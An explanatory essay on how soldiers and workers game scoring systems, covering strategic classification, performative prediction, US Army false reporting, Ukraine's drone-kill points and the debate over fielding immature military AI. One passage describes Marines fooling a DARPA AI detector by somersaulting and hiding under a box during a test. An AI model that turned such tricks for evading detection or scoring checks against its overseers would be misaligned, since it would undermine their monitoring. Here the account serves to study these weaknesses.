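*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out a serious limitation of the original model, which assumes that people's true quality stays the same whatever they do. That assumption is reasonable for unread books but not for a soldier who trains harder. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response improvement if it makes the true outcome better, and gaming if it changes only the prediction.

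If soldiers learn that the headset rewards them for looking at every corner of a room within three seconds, one might spend a month practising how to clear rooms and get quicker at spotting armed opponents. Another might learn to sweep his eyes across the corners in time without taking in what is there. The headset would record the same eye movements and give both soldiers the same score.

The army can't tell from its records whether rewarding a habit will make soldiers better or only raise their scores. Suppose soldiers who check corners quickly also spot more opponents. The habit may help them do it, in which case soldiers who adopt it will get better. Or experience may give soldiers both the skill and the habit, while the habit does nothing by itself, so adopting it will only raise their scores. Both explanations fit the records equally well.

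Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that hires programmers partly for their contributions to open-source software. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which measured features cause which others, and no amount of ordinary performance records removes this difficulty.

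An army could learn more from an experiment. It could teach a random half of a company to check corners quickly, then compare how many opponents each half spots in an exercise where nobody scores eye movements. To judge the rule itself, it would also need to know how soldiers respond to it in practice. If $Y$ is a soldier's true performance, the improvement that a rule $f$ causes is

$$I(f) = \text{average } Y \text{ after soldiers respond to } f - \text{average } Y \text{ before}.$$

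If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule encourages improvement on average, although some soldiers may still be gaming it.

A measure can encourage good performance without causing it. A soldier's time in a three-kilometre run doesn't make him fit, but if officers watch the course so that he can't cheat, the easiest way to run faster is to train. Miller and colleagues give a worked example in which a rule that uses only a measure of this kind still leads people to improve. The outcome depends on whether people find it easier to change the measure directly or to change the underlying quality it reflects.

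*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) therefore treats gaming and improvement as separate actions, each with its own required effort and chance of success. Suppose a soldier needs ten more points to get a posting worth 10 units to him. Faking the points takes effort worth 5 units and always works, so he ends up 5 units ahead. Training takes effort worth 7 units and works 90% of the time, so he ends up only 2 units ahead on average, and he fakes. But if he expects to need the skill in combat and values it at another 4 units, training leaves him $0.9 \times 14 - 7 = 5.6$ units ahead on average, and he trains. Soldiers may have a stronger reason than loan applicants to want the real skill, provided they believe the headset measures something useful.

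Some gaming makes a score more accurate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that people's strategic responses can correct an algorithm's mistakes. For example, an eye tracker that works badly through glasses might give a good soldier a low score. If he learns to hold his head so that the tracker can detect his eyes, his score rises and the army assesses him more accurately, even though his skill hasn't changed.

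### When a model changes its own data

When people change their behaviour, developers usually retrain the model on new data. But the new data come from people who were responding to the old model. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the prediction influences what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, credit Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020 and describe everyday cases. If a video service predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and congest it.

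Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the broader theory assumes that people's data change smoothly when the model changes. It doesn't need to explain why people respond.

Write $\theta$ for a model and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people produce once the institution uses it. A model $\theta_S$ is a stable point if it fits the data from its own use at least as well as any other model would:

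$$\theta_S \text{ minimises } \text{Error}(\theta, D(\theta_S)).$$

The best model, $\theta_O$, takes into account that a different model would produce different data:

$$\theta_O \text{ minimises } \text{Error}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

Suppose the army first sets the passing score at 70 and later finds out which of the 500 soldiers it scored were really qualified. It then changes the passing score to the one that would have produced the fewest mistakes on the scores it saw. The soldiers respond to the new passing score, and the cycle repeats.

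When the bar is at 70, only ten of the 110 soldiers who score exactly 70 are qualified, so the army raises it to 71. The fakers then raise their scores to 71, and the army moves the bar again. Once the bar reaches 75, however, 60 of the 110 soldiers who score exactly that are qualified. Moving it to 76 would seem to reject those 60 to keep out 50 unqualified soldiers, so the army leaves it at 75.

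A bar of 75 is a stable point, and it lets in 50 unqualified soldiers. A bar of 80 would let in none, but the army can't see this in its data, because no soldier fakes a score of 80 until he needs one. A bar of 80 appears to reject 100 qualified soldiers when the army judges it by the scores that soldiers produce under a bar of 75. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model.

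Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that it does so if the error measure is suitably well behaved and

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\beta$ is how strongly changed data affect training, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best fit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance. If people respond too strongly, each new model can disturb the data more than retraining corrects for. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in such cases there may be no single stable model, or it may be impractical to compute.

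Even predictions that come true can be bad. Suppose instructors coach recruits according to their predicted chance of passing a course, and recruits end up passing exactly as often as the model predicts. If the model gives everyone a 50% chance, half pass, and if it gives everyone 90%, nine-tenths pass. The model is perfectly calibrated in either case, but in the first the army learns no more about each recruit than it would from a coin toss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can pass very demanding tests of calibration after deployment and still have the largest possible error.

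### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

These problems are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Milli and colleagues use Campbell's law as another name for it, but the psychologist Donald Campbell also warned that relying on a measure can corrupt the activity it is meant to monitor. Under Goodhart's law, the army would learn less from headset scores. Soldiers might also get worse at clearing rooms, as Campbell's warning implies, because they spend their training time practising eye movements.

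In the model, whether the target stays a good measure depends on the cost of faking. If a fake point cost more than 10 units, nobody would fake, and the target would still be a good measure. If faking cost nothing, everyone would pass, and the score would be useless. At 1 unit per point, a bar of 80 still selects the right soldiers, but the 110 whose honest scores run from 70 to 80 all show 80, so the army can't pick out the best of them. The measure works worst when some soldiers can fake more easily than others, since a high score may then reflect access to a practice headset.

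### Do people respond this rationally?

The calculations so far assume that soldiers know the rule and respond to it in the best possible way, but often they can't. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that people can respond only if they anticipate the rule and the behaviour isn't already fixed. For example, a soldier can still change his eye movements, but his disciplinary record from last year is fixed.

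People who can't see the scoring rule may still learn from its results. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to past decisions because the current rule is hidden. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* describes other models, in which unqualified people imitate qualified ones. A soldier might copy everything last year's successful candidates did, including habits that made no difference, and might also pick up some real skill.

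Even people who know the scoring rule misjudge how to respond to it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans how a family member should spend ten hours preparing a college application. A bar chart accurately showed them how much weight an AI system gave each part, such as the interview or the résumé. Each extra hour on the same part eventually added less to the score.

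| Parts of the application | Participants | Found a best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, with similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, with unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, with unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

Participants given unequal weights typically spent too little time on the most important part. With four parts, they spent about four hours too few on it on average. Of the 24 participants, 18 spent time on a LinkedIn profile, which was never worthwhile. The survey took only a few minutes and the application was imaginary, so people with a career at stake would probably think more carefully. But a headset that combines dozens of measurements would be much harder to work out than a chart with four bars.

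Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that clumsy gaming can harm the institution doing the scoring. Unqualified people may exceed the passing score while qualified people fall short of it, especially if the institution has raised that score because it expects everyone to game the system.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake over-defence. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If soldiers feel each unit of cost as 2.25 units, the paper's default weight, they will fake at most four points for the posting. With the bar at 80, the 60 qualified soldiers whose honest scores are between 70 and 75 give up, and the army wrongly rejects them. The right bar would have been 74. The opposite mistake, under-defence, happens when people game more than the institution expected, perhaps because they overestimate a small chance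 of success.

Lv and colleagues tested classifiers on six datasets with simulated people. Classifiers built for rational people were 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate when the simulated people had psychological biases. Classifiers built with those biases in mind did 9 to 13 points better on the same people. These results show that a wrong assumption about behaviour can make a classifier less accurate, but the researchers simulated the biases using the same psychological theory that they built into their classifier, and real soldiers may have different biases.

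Advice from chatbots could make people behave more as the rational model predicts. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law-school admissions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised them on where to put their effort without seeing the decision rule. In most settings, the advice raised scores about as much on average as the rational model predicted, and GPT-5's advice exceeded that prediction in two. The advice also raised people's real qualifications by similar amounts, so following it wasn't just gaming.

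The simulated people followed the advice exactly, but real people might not. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how well the rational model fits human behaviour. They also studied settings for which the internet is full of advice, and a chatbot would have much less information about how a military headset calculates its scores.

The model is therefore more reliable for predicting who will be tempted to game the system than for choosing the exact threshold. Those most likely to be tempted are people just below the threshold who can easily change their scores. The model's predictions may also become more accurate the longer a system is in use. Participants in the college experiment had one attempt and nobody to discuss it with, but a soldier who trains with a headset every month gets many attempts, and if he works out what raises his score, he can tell the rest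 of his company.

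## Have soldiers and workers gamed the systems that score them?

Soldiers and workers have gamed scores, but in the best-documented military cases people, not AI, compile the scores. Those cases involve compliance reports in the US Army and a Ukrainian scheme in which human analysts award points for drone strikes. Verbruggen gave no example of anyone gaming the training headset or the project for predicting which clearance holders might betray their trust.

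Soldiers have much the same reasons to game a score whether a clerk or a model calculates it, so these cases are useful evidence about motives. They are weaker evidence about how often soldiers would go undetected, because software can accept a suspicious report that an experienced clerk might spot, but it can also compare thousands of reports that no clerk has time to read.

The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, shows how easily soldiers could game a measure of AI use. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that the platform had 1.5 million users six months after its launch in December 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that staff used it to create 100,000 agents. But The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed no error rates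 or assessment of output quality. If commanders began rating units on their use of the platform, a unit could improve its figures by having everyone log in once or by creating agents that nobody needs.

That risk is hypothetical. So far, the pressure to use the platform has come from emails and posters, and it doesn't always work. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit told DefenseScoop that the platform had been "shoved into our face" without any training, and he decided not to use it for now.

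### False reports in the US Army

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many at first denied ever giving a false report, but examples usually came up after about 20 minutes of discussion.

Much of the problem was that the Army required more training than units had time to complete. A 2002 study at the US Army War College found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, so even a commander who used every day would have left about 14% of the training undone. In 2012, Army inspectors looked at 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory tasks in the Army's deployment cycle. Headquarters still expected reports of full compliance, so officers decided which tasks to do and which to report as done without doing them.

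| What the Army wanted to know | What officers described |
|---|---|
| Whether each soldier had taken an online course | One soldier took it nine times, once for each member of his squad |
| How many vehicles were ready | A captain reported 90% for months, but expected them all to break down if they had to move |
| Whether a soldier's leave travel was risky | Soldiers picked the answers they knew the form wanted |
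| What happened in each contact with the enemy | Some officers didn't report contacts, and one reused old slides |
| How ready local partner forces were | Ratings fell when an American unit arrived and rose before it left |
| How close a lieutenant had been to an explosion | A captain changed the distance so that the lieutenant could stay with his unit |

The travel form is the closest of these to an automated assessment, since soldiers had learned which answers would get their leave approved. Wong and Gerras also cite a case that closely resembles the textbook model of gaming. A promotion board found that officers had recorded senior sergeants as taller than they were, which brought the sergeants' weight within Army limits and took less effort than losing weight.

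Some of these reports could have led to deaths. The captain who changed the distance did not want a lieutenant with a possible brain injury to be evacuated, because he feared the platoon would be without a leader in the middle of a handover. He meant to protect his soldiers, but he kept information from the people responsible for the lieutenant's medical care. The captain with the unreliable vehicles gave his superiors a false idea of what they could send into the field the next day.

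False reporting also means that nobody believes the figures. Officers on the Army staff in the Pentagon admitted that they knew the data was wrong, and one said he used to send in inaccurate reports himself. People can discount reports they distrust, but developers who don't know the reports are unreliable will train a model on them as if they were accurate. With the partner-force ratings, for example, a model might learn that the best predictor of a local unit's readiness rating is how soon the Americans are due to go home. It could then predict the next rating very accurately and still be useless for judging whether the unit can fight.

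Wong and Gerras did not measure how common these practices were, and their discussions with officers cannot support their claim that most Army officers routinely lie. The accounts are still persuasive evidence that the practices occurred, because officers who send reports and officers who receive them described the same ones at several bases.

The discussions also suggest that some kinds of report are more honest than others. One officer said that people send prompt, accurate messages about enemy contact and casualty evacuation because they know why headquarters needs them. Another took care over anything his commander would read, but took less care over figures for a staff office if they wouldn't affect an important decision. Routine staff data of that kind is easy to collect in bulk, which makes it attractive for training a model.

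Long before AI, American commanders in Vietnam judged progress partly by counts of enemy dead and ratings of each hamlet's security, which gave officers a reason to inflate both. Wong and Gerras quote a 1970 War College study that found inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army" at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general. A captain told the researchers that officers had to lie, cheat and steal to meet their superiors' impossible demands and statistical requirements. The study's finding was about reporting in general, so it doesn't show how inflated the body counts were.

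### Ukraine's points for verified kills

Ukraine has tied the supply of weapons to a score. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, units upload videos of their strikes to Delta, the military's battlefield information system. Analysts in Kyiv check the videos and award points, which units spend on drones and other equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, more than 400 units have joined the current version and ordered over UAH 33 billion (roughly $750 million) of equipment in less than a year.

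Officials use the points to steer the crews. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as digital minister and is now defence minister, told the BBC that motivation visibly changes when his team changes the point values. A crew that switches targets in response is doing what officials wanted, not gaming the scheme. Problems arise when officials set the wrong values, or when crews earn points without helping the war effort.

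The list of point values has changed a great deal. Destroying a tank earns 40 points and immobilising one earns 20, according to the defence publisher Janes. Killing a Russian soldier first earned 2 points and later 6, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) gives 12 for an infantryman. At 40 points, a tank was worth as much as 20 soldiers at first, then about seven, then about three.

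Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, an opinion article with interviews, writes that the early point values led some drone crews to chase armoured vehicles while ignoring infantry who were getting dangerously close. The crews destroyed real vehicles and reported them truthfully, so they weren't cheating, but the points were a poor guide to what mattered most at that moment. Commanders argued about this at a monthly meeting and raised the points for infantry.

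Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, thought the correction went too far. In mid-2025, he complained that crews earned up to 12 points for an infantryman but 3.2 for a skilled Russian drone operator, who was a far greater threat. He also said that crews no longer had a reason to hunt air-defence systems. Officials later made a drone operator worth twice as much as an infantryman, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. In December 2026, the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported another change, which gives air-defence units five times as many points for a jet-powered attack drone as for an ordinary Shahed.

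Some of what soldiers describe is outright gaming. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. A second strike can be useful, because the enemy can tow away a damaged tank and repair it. But a crew that strikes only for the points uses up a drone that could have stopped a target that was still moving.

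Shevko describes other problems that never appear in a unit's score. Some units withheld intelligence from neighbouring units. Others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, which left the quiet positions vulnerable. Crews also need two videos of each kill, one from the attacking drone and one from a second drone that shows the result, so proving a kill takes effort that could go into the next attack. A pilot whose regiment flies 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines said that missions the regiment can't film don't count.

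This also affects the scheme's data. Fedorov values the scheme partly because it shows which equipment works and where. If crews avoid missions they can't film, or fly them without credit, the records will understate what those missions achieve, and officials may buy less of the equipment they need. The scores also depend on how many drones a unit already has. A unit with plenty earns more points and so gets more drones, while a new unit struggles to earn its first ones, so a new unit's low score doesn't prove that its pilots are worse.

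Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames the abuses on a minority of selfish commanders. He told Shevko about two units that together destroyed three vehicles. Credit for one vehicle was contested, and each commander insisted that the other take the credit. The points therefore don't force anyone to behave badly. But every army has selfish commanders, and under this scheme a commander who shares intelligence may help a rival win drones he wanted for his own unit.

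All of this evidence is anecdotal. The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers, including praise from a soldier who said the scheme motivated exhausted men. Nobody has published the share of claims that analysts reject or the number of drones that crews waste on disabled targets. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) warns that pilots might send several drones at one target or take needless risks for points, but presents these as likely effects of any such scheme, not as observations.

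In April 2026, Fedorov said that the decision to raise the reward for killing or seriously wounding Russian soldiers had "paid off", and reported more than 35,300 such casualties in March, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). He may be right, but the figure can't prove it. Russia had begun to rely more on small groups of infantry, which gave crews more soldiers to attack. If the count comes from the videos that earn points, it would also rise if crews filmed more of their kills without killing more people.

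#### Claims of faked strikes

A widely shared video on Russian channels claimed that Ukrainian soldiers earn points by uploading old or AI-generated footage bought from a site called StrikeVidMarket, but this allegation deserves no weight. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* found no such site, no named authors and a narrator whose voice was almost certainly synthetic. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and has an interest in the matter, but others can check those details. Its debunking doesn't prove that no crew has ever submitted a false clip.

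Claims about the other side need similar caution. *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, published by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media and citing The Moscow Times, reports that Russian soldiers have passed off their own downed drones as Ukrainian to collect bonuses. By its account, the soldiers shot the drones down because of poor coordination, not for the bonuses, and lied about them afterwards.

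### Drivers, couriers and quotas

Civilian workers have gamed software more directly, because software already assigns many of them jobs and sets their pay. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told the television station WJLA how they switched off their apps together for a minute or two. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised passengers' fares, and the drivers then logged back on. In 2020, Bloomberg reported that delivery drivers near Chicago had hung phones in trees close to the pick-up point, because Amazon's software offered orders to the nearest phone. Honest drivers lost work as a result.

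Both groups worked out a rule that the company hadn't explained to them. They could do this because they saw the results of every attempt within minutes and could share what they learned. The reports show that workers find such tricks but don't show how many use them.

Operators also game safeguards. Tesla's driver-assistance system checks that drivers are paying attention partly by sensing their hands on the steering wheel. A company sold a weight that clipped to the wheel and imitated a hand, until the US road-safety regulator ordered it to stop in 2018. Some drivers used the weight, so the car could record them as attentive while they looked at their phones.

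A quota can turn human review of AI into the same kind of proxy. Suppose a reviewer has to clear $q$ recommendations an hour, and a proper check takes $t$ minutes. If $qt$ is more than 60, the largest share he can check properly is

$$\frac{60}{q \times t}.$$

An operator who must clear 60 items an hour, when a proper check takes two minutes, can properly check half of them at most. American company commanders similarly had more required training than days to do it in, and they reported that everything was done. An Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, a rate of 180 an hour. If a proper check took ten minutes, he could have done six an hour.

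A reviewer under such a quota may approve the machine's recommendations even though he distrusts it, because his superiors count approvals. The cause would then be neither complacency nor bias towards the machine, and training him to be more sceptical wouldn't give him more time to review each recommendation.

### Why fooling a detector is different

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a well-known story from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a system to detect people approaching a squad. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. The story sounds like gaming, but the Marines were trying to evade a system that detected people, not one that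 scored them.

All eight avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise walking people, and none of these five looked like a walking person.

The Marines were testers whose job was to find the system's weaknesses, and their success gave the developers useful information. The software wasn't assessing them for a posting or a promotion. An enemy who hid under a box would be practising deception, which armies have always expected and can't forbid. Gaming, as Verbruggen meant it, comes from people on the same side as the system's owner, and the owner can change the rules they work under and discipline them if they cheat.

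The exercise suggests that motivated people can quickly find a model's blind spots. The Marines needed only a day, although they had probably learned a lot from helping to produce the training data. This was one exercise with eight people, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the results didn't reflect what AI could do by 2023.

### How far do these cases apply to soldiers scored by AI?

A soldier who falsifies a record can go to prison, while an airport driver who tricks an app risks only losing access to it. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine starts checks* that a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander faces up to 12 years on charges of issuing false combat orders, which brought in $15,600 of combat pay. The case does not involve drone points, and as far as is known, investigators caught him without AI.

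Such penalties should make soldiers more careful than drivers, but they apply mainly to provable lies. A soldier breaks no law by moving his eyes in the way a headset scores highly, and a drone crew that attacks a disabled vehicle can submit two genuine videos of the hit. Most of the Ukrainian complaints concern behaviour of this kind, as one would expect if video checks make false claims risky but leave the choice of targets to the crew.

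Punishment also deters people only if they expect to be caught. Suppose honestly reporting 85% compliance does 10 units of damage to an officer's career, because every other commander has reported 100%, and being caught in a false report does 100 units. He is better off lying if the chance of being caught is below 10%. Discipline can even make matters worse if superiors punish the honest 85% more often than the false 100%. Officers told Wong and Gerras that they feared being the only one to admit a shortfall while the Army was cutting personnel.

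Career stakes can tempt people to cheat even in jobs with strict rules and close supervision. At one US Air Force base, nearly half of the nuclear missile launch officers took part in cheating on a proficiency exam or knew about it. After a sailor reported that someone had offered him the answers to a test, the Navy suspended 30 senior instructors who trained sailors to run nuclear reactors.

An AI assessor could make dishonesty easier in one respect. Wong and Gerras argue that people find it harder to lie to their commander's face than to tick a false box, and that each step between a person and the lie makes lying more comfortable. Software that takes its data from forms adds another step. If a headset records eye movements instead, a soldier who games it has no form to sign and may not feel that he is lying.

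Soldiers who expect to need a skill in combat still have a reason to learn it rather than fake it. Some officers similarly took more care over casualty reports than over training reports. But an army that fields an AI assessor before testing it can't show soldiers that the scores measure anything useful.

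## Why do armed forces field AI before it is ready?

Officials who field AI early often know that its testing is unfinished. They argue that delay is more dangerous, because soldiers have to fight with worse tools in the meantime and rivals won't wait. Critics answer that untested systems can kill people too, and that a rapid rollout spreads their mistakes. Which side is right depends largely on what happens after a system goes wrong in use.

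### The case for speed

US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth put the argument bluntly in a speech to military leaders and defence companies in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the Pentagon buys something flawed or wastes its money. Operational risk is the chance that soldiers die or fail in their mission, for example because they lacked something they needed.

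Hegseth said that an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands today is far better than a perfect one that never leaves testing, and that companies can supply the rest later. His main example of delay was the Pentagon's process for setting requirements, which often took more than 300 days to approve a single document. By then, he said, the threat had changed. He cancelled the process and promised to remove "excessive testing oversight".

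Delaying a useful tool can lead to avoidable deaths. If a tool that warns crews of approaching drones would save five lives a month, 60 people would die during another year of testing whom the tool would have saved. No investigator would trace those deaths to the testers, but if the tool caused one fatal accident, everyone would know whom to blame. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to test for too long.

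Supporters also point to rivals' progress. The Council on Foreign Relations considers falling behind a far greater danger now than overspending or buying weapons faster than the services can absorb them, which used to be the main risks. China is rapidly producing missiles, ships and drones, some of which appear to match or surpass American ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, says the department has historically used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).

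Some improvements are possible only through use. Maven's developers couldn't retrain its models on pictures of Russian tanks in Ukraine until after the 2022 invasion, because the pictures didn't exist before then. The Associated Press reports that Hegseth's overhaul of American weapons buying also followed lessons from Ukraine's drone war.

The process that AI replaces also produces errors. CSET describes the Army's manual method of finding a target, getting permission to fire and choosing a weapon as inefficient and prone to error at every step. Tired people misread images, and the mistaken 2021 Kabul drone strike was carried out without Maven. On this view, a new system should have to be better than the existing process, not perfect.

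### Speed as policy

Hegseth turned these arguments into orders in the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He didn't estimate either risk or define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

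He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to get suppliers' latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing future models. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't required by law.

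The strategy also set up seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One is GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform. Another is Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The 30-day target applies to models for both projects, even though a bad recommendation in the kill chain can kill someone, whereas a bad chatbot answer usually just wastes time.

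Thirty days is long enough to test a new model on stored images or questions, but rarely long enough to learn how crews use it late in a shift or whether it works in another season. Hegseth wants to learn this in the field, by having soldiers try AI tools continuously and getting feedback to developers within days. In practice, this moves much of the testing to after fielding.

Whether that works depends on what the Pentagon measures. Hegseth asked for figures on how quickly it deploys tools, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact, so project managers have a reason to raise usage whether or not the tool helps. Hegseth didn't ask for error rates, although a good measure of mission impact would account for errors.

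### What the 18th Airborne Corps did

The 18th Airborne Corps' work on the Maven Smart System is the best American evidence that moving fast can work. CSET interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the corps' exercises. Developers worked toward goals rather than a fixed list of requirements, in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release. The cycles matched the corps' exercises, so developers soon learned whether a change had helped.

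Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. The programme sometimes gave several suppliers the same task and compared the results. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they told the developers, who improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

The corps' leaders didn't claim the system was finished. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the deputy commander, gave it a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

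This supports Hegseth's claim that soldiers can improve unfinished software by using it. But the corps did much of its learning in exercises, where mistakes did little harm. These began in 2020 around a table in the headquarters basement, according to the Department of War. CSET says each one progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, so a misidentified vehicle led to a repeat of the exercise rather than a death. The programme also paid a company, MORSE, to test the software continuously.

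CSET gives part of the credit to mature technology and part to unusually capable officers who understood combat, software and contracts. The corps moved fast by testing often, so its example is a poor argument for treating tests as an obstacle. CSET chose to study a success, and other programmes may have moved just as fast and failed, so this case can't show how often the approach works.

### The case against

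In 2020, Verbruggen predicted that hype, vendors' promises and fear of an arms race would push armed forces to field AI too early. Her evidence of hype was that the public expected human-level AI decades sooner than experts did. AI has since improved faster than those experts expected, so that gap is now weak evidence of hype. Her argument about vendors holds up better. Technology companies have an incentive to promise a product before they can build it, because the promise attracts the money they need. Some have sold "autonomous" products that people secretly operated.

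Companies can also make a weak system look good by simplifying its surroundings. Verbruggen gives the example of self-driving cars on roads closed to cyclists and pedestrians. A military demonstration on an open range, with no decoys or civilians, could mislead buyers in the same way.

Fear of a race can make both sides worse off. Suppose two rival armies are each deciding whether to field an immature system. An army that fields it loses 1 unit to accidents. If only one army fields it, that army gains an advantage worth 3 units, while its rival loses 4. If both field it, the advantages cancel out and each army still loses 1 unit to accidents.

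| | Rival waits | Rival fields |
|---|---|---|
| Own result from waiting | 0 | −4 |
| Own result from fielding | 2 | −1 |

Each army does better by fielding immature AI, whatever its rival does. Both therefore field it and each loses 1 unit, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. This supports the claim that one army can't safely wait alone, but it also shows why a mutual limit could help both.

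The conclusion depends on the immature system giving a real advantage. If it gives none, an army that fields it only suffers the accidents, so each army does better to wait. Hype is therefore especially harmful in a race, because an army that overestimates its rival's AI may rush out its own needlessly.

The more a system is used, the more errors it makes. CSET reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. At that pace, a 1% error rate would mean ten mistakes an hour. A shared model's mistakes are also more uniform than people's. If one analyst in 100 mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, the other 99 can still identify it correctly, but a mistake by the model they all use would appear on every analyst's screen.

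In March 2026, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people work with machines, made the broadest case against early fielding in *The AI Danger In the Making*. It warned that the push for "untested, immature AI" endangers troops and bystanders and weakens national defence. It argued that AI isn't yet reliable in complex settings, and that relying on it makes its supervisors worse at their job because they may not understand what the system is doing, lose their manual skills and notice dangerous behaviour too late.

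The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) wants Congress to ban AI from defence, aviation, health care, power and transport unless developers test it in the setting where it will be used and protect it from manipulation. Developers would also have to show that it helps people understand its decisions and catch its errors.

The argument about supervisors is stronger than the claims about AI itself, because it rests on decades of experiments. The claims about AI rest partly on evidence from older systems, including a 2024 test of the chatbots ChatGPT and Bard. HFES cites no case in which an untested military AI system harmed anyone. Its proposed ban is also very broad. It would treat a program that schedules repairs much like one that recommends targets, even though scheduling mistakes are far easier to correct.

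### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The argument over readiness became a legal dispute in 2026. Anthropic's model Claude was already in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, in line with the January strategy. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

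Anthropic's chief executive gave reliability as a main reason for the second refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. He said these weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and he supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

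The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He said it simply wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, and that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's new contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

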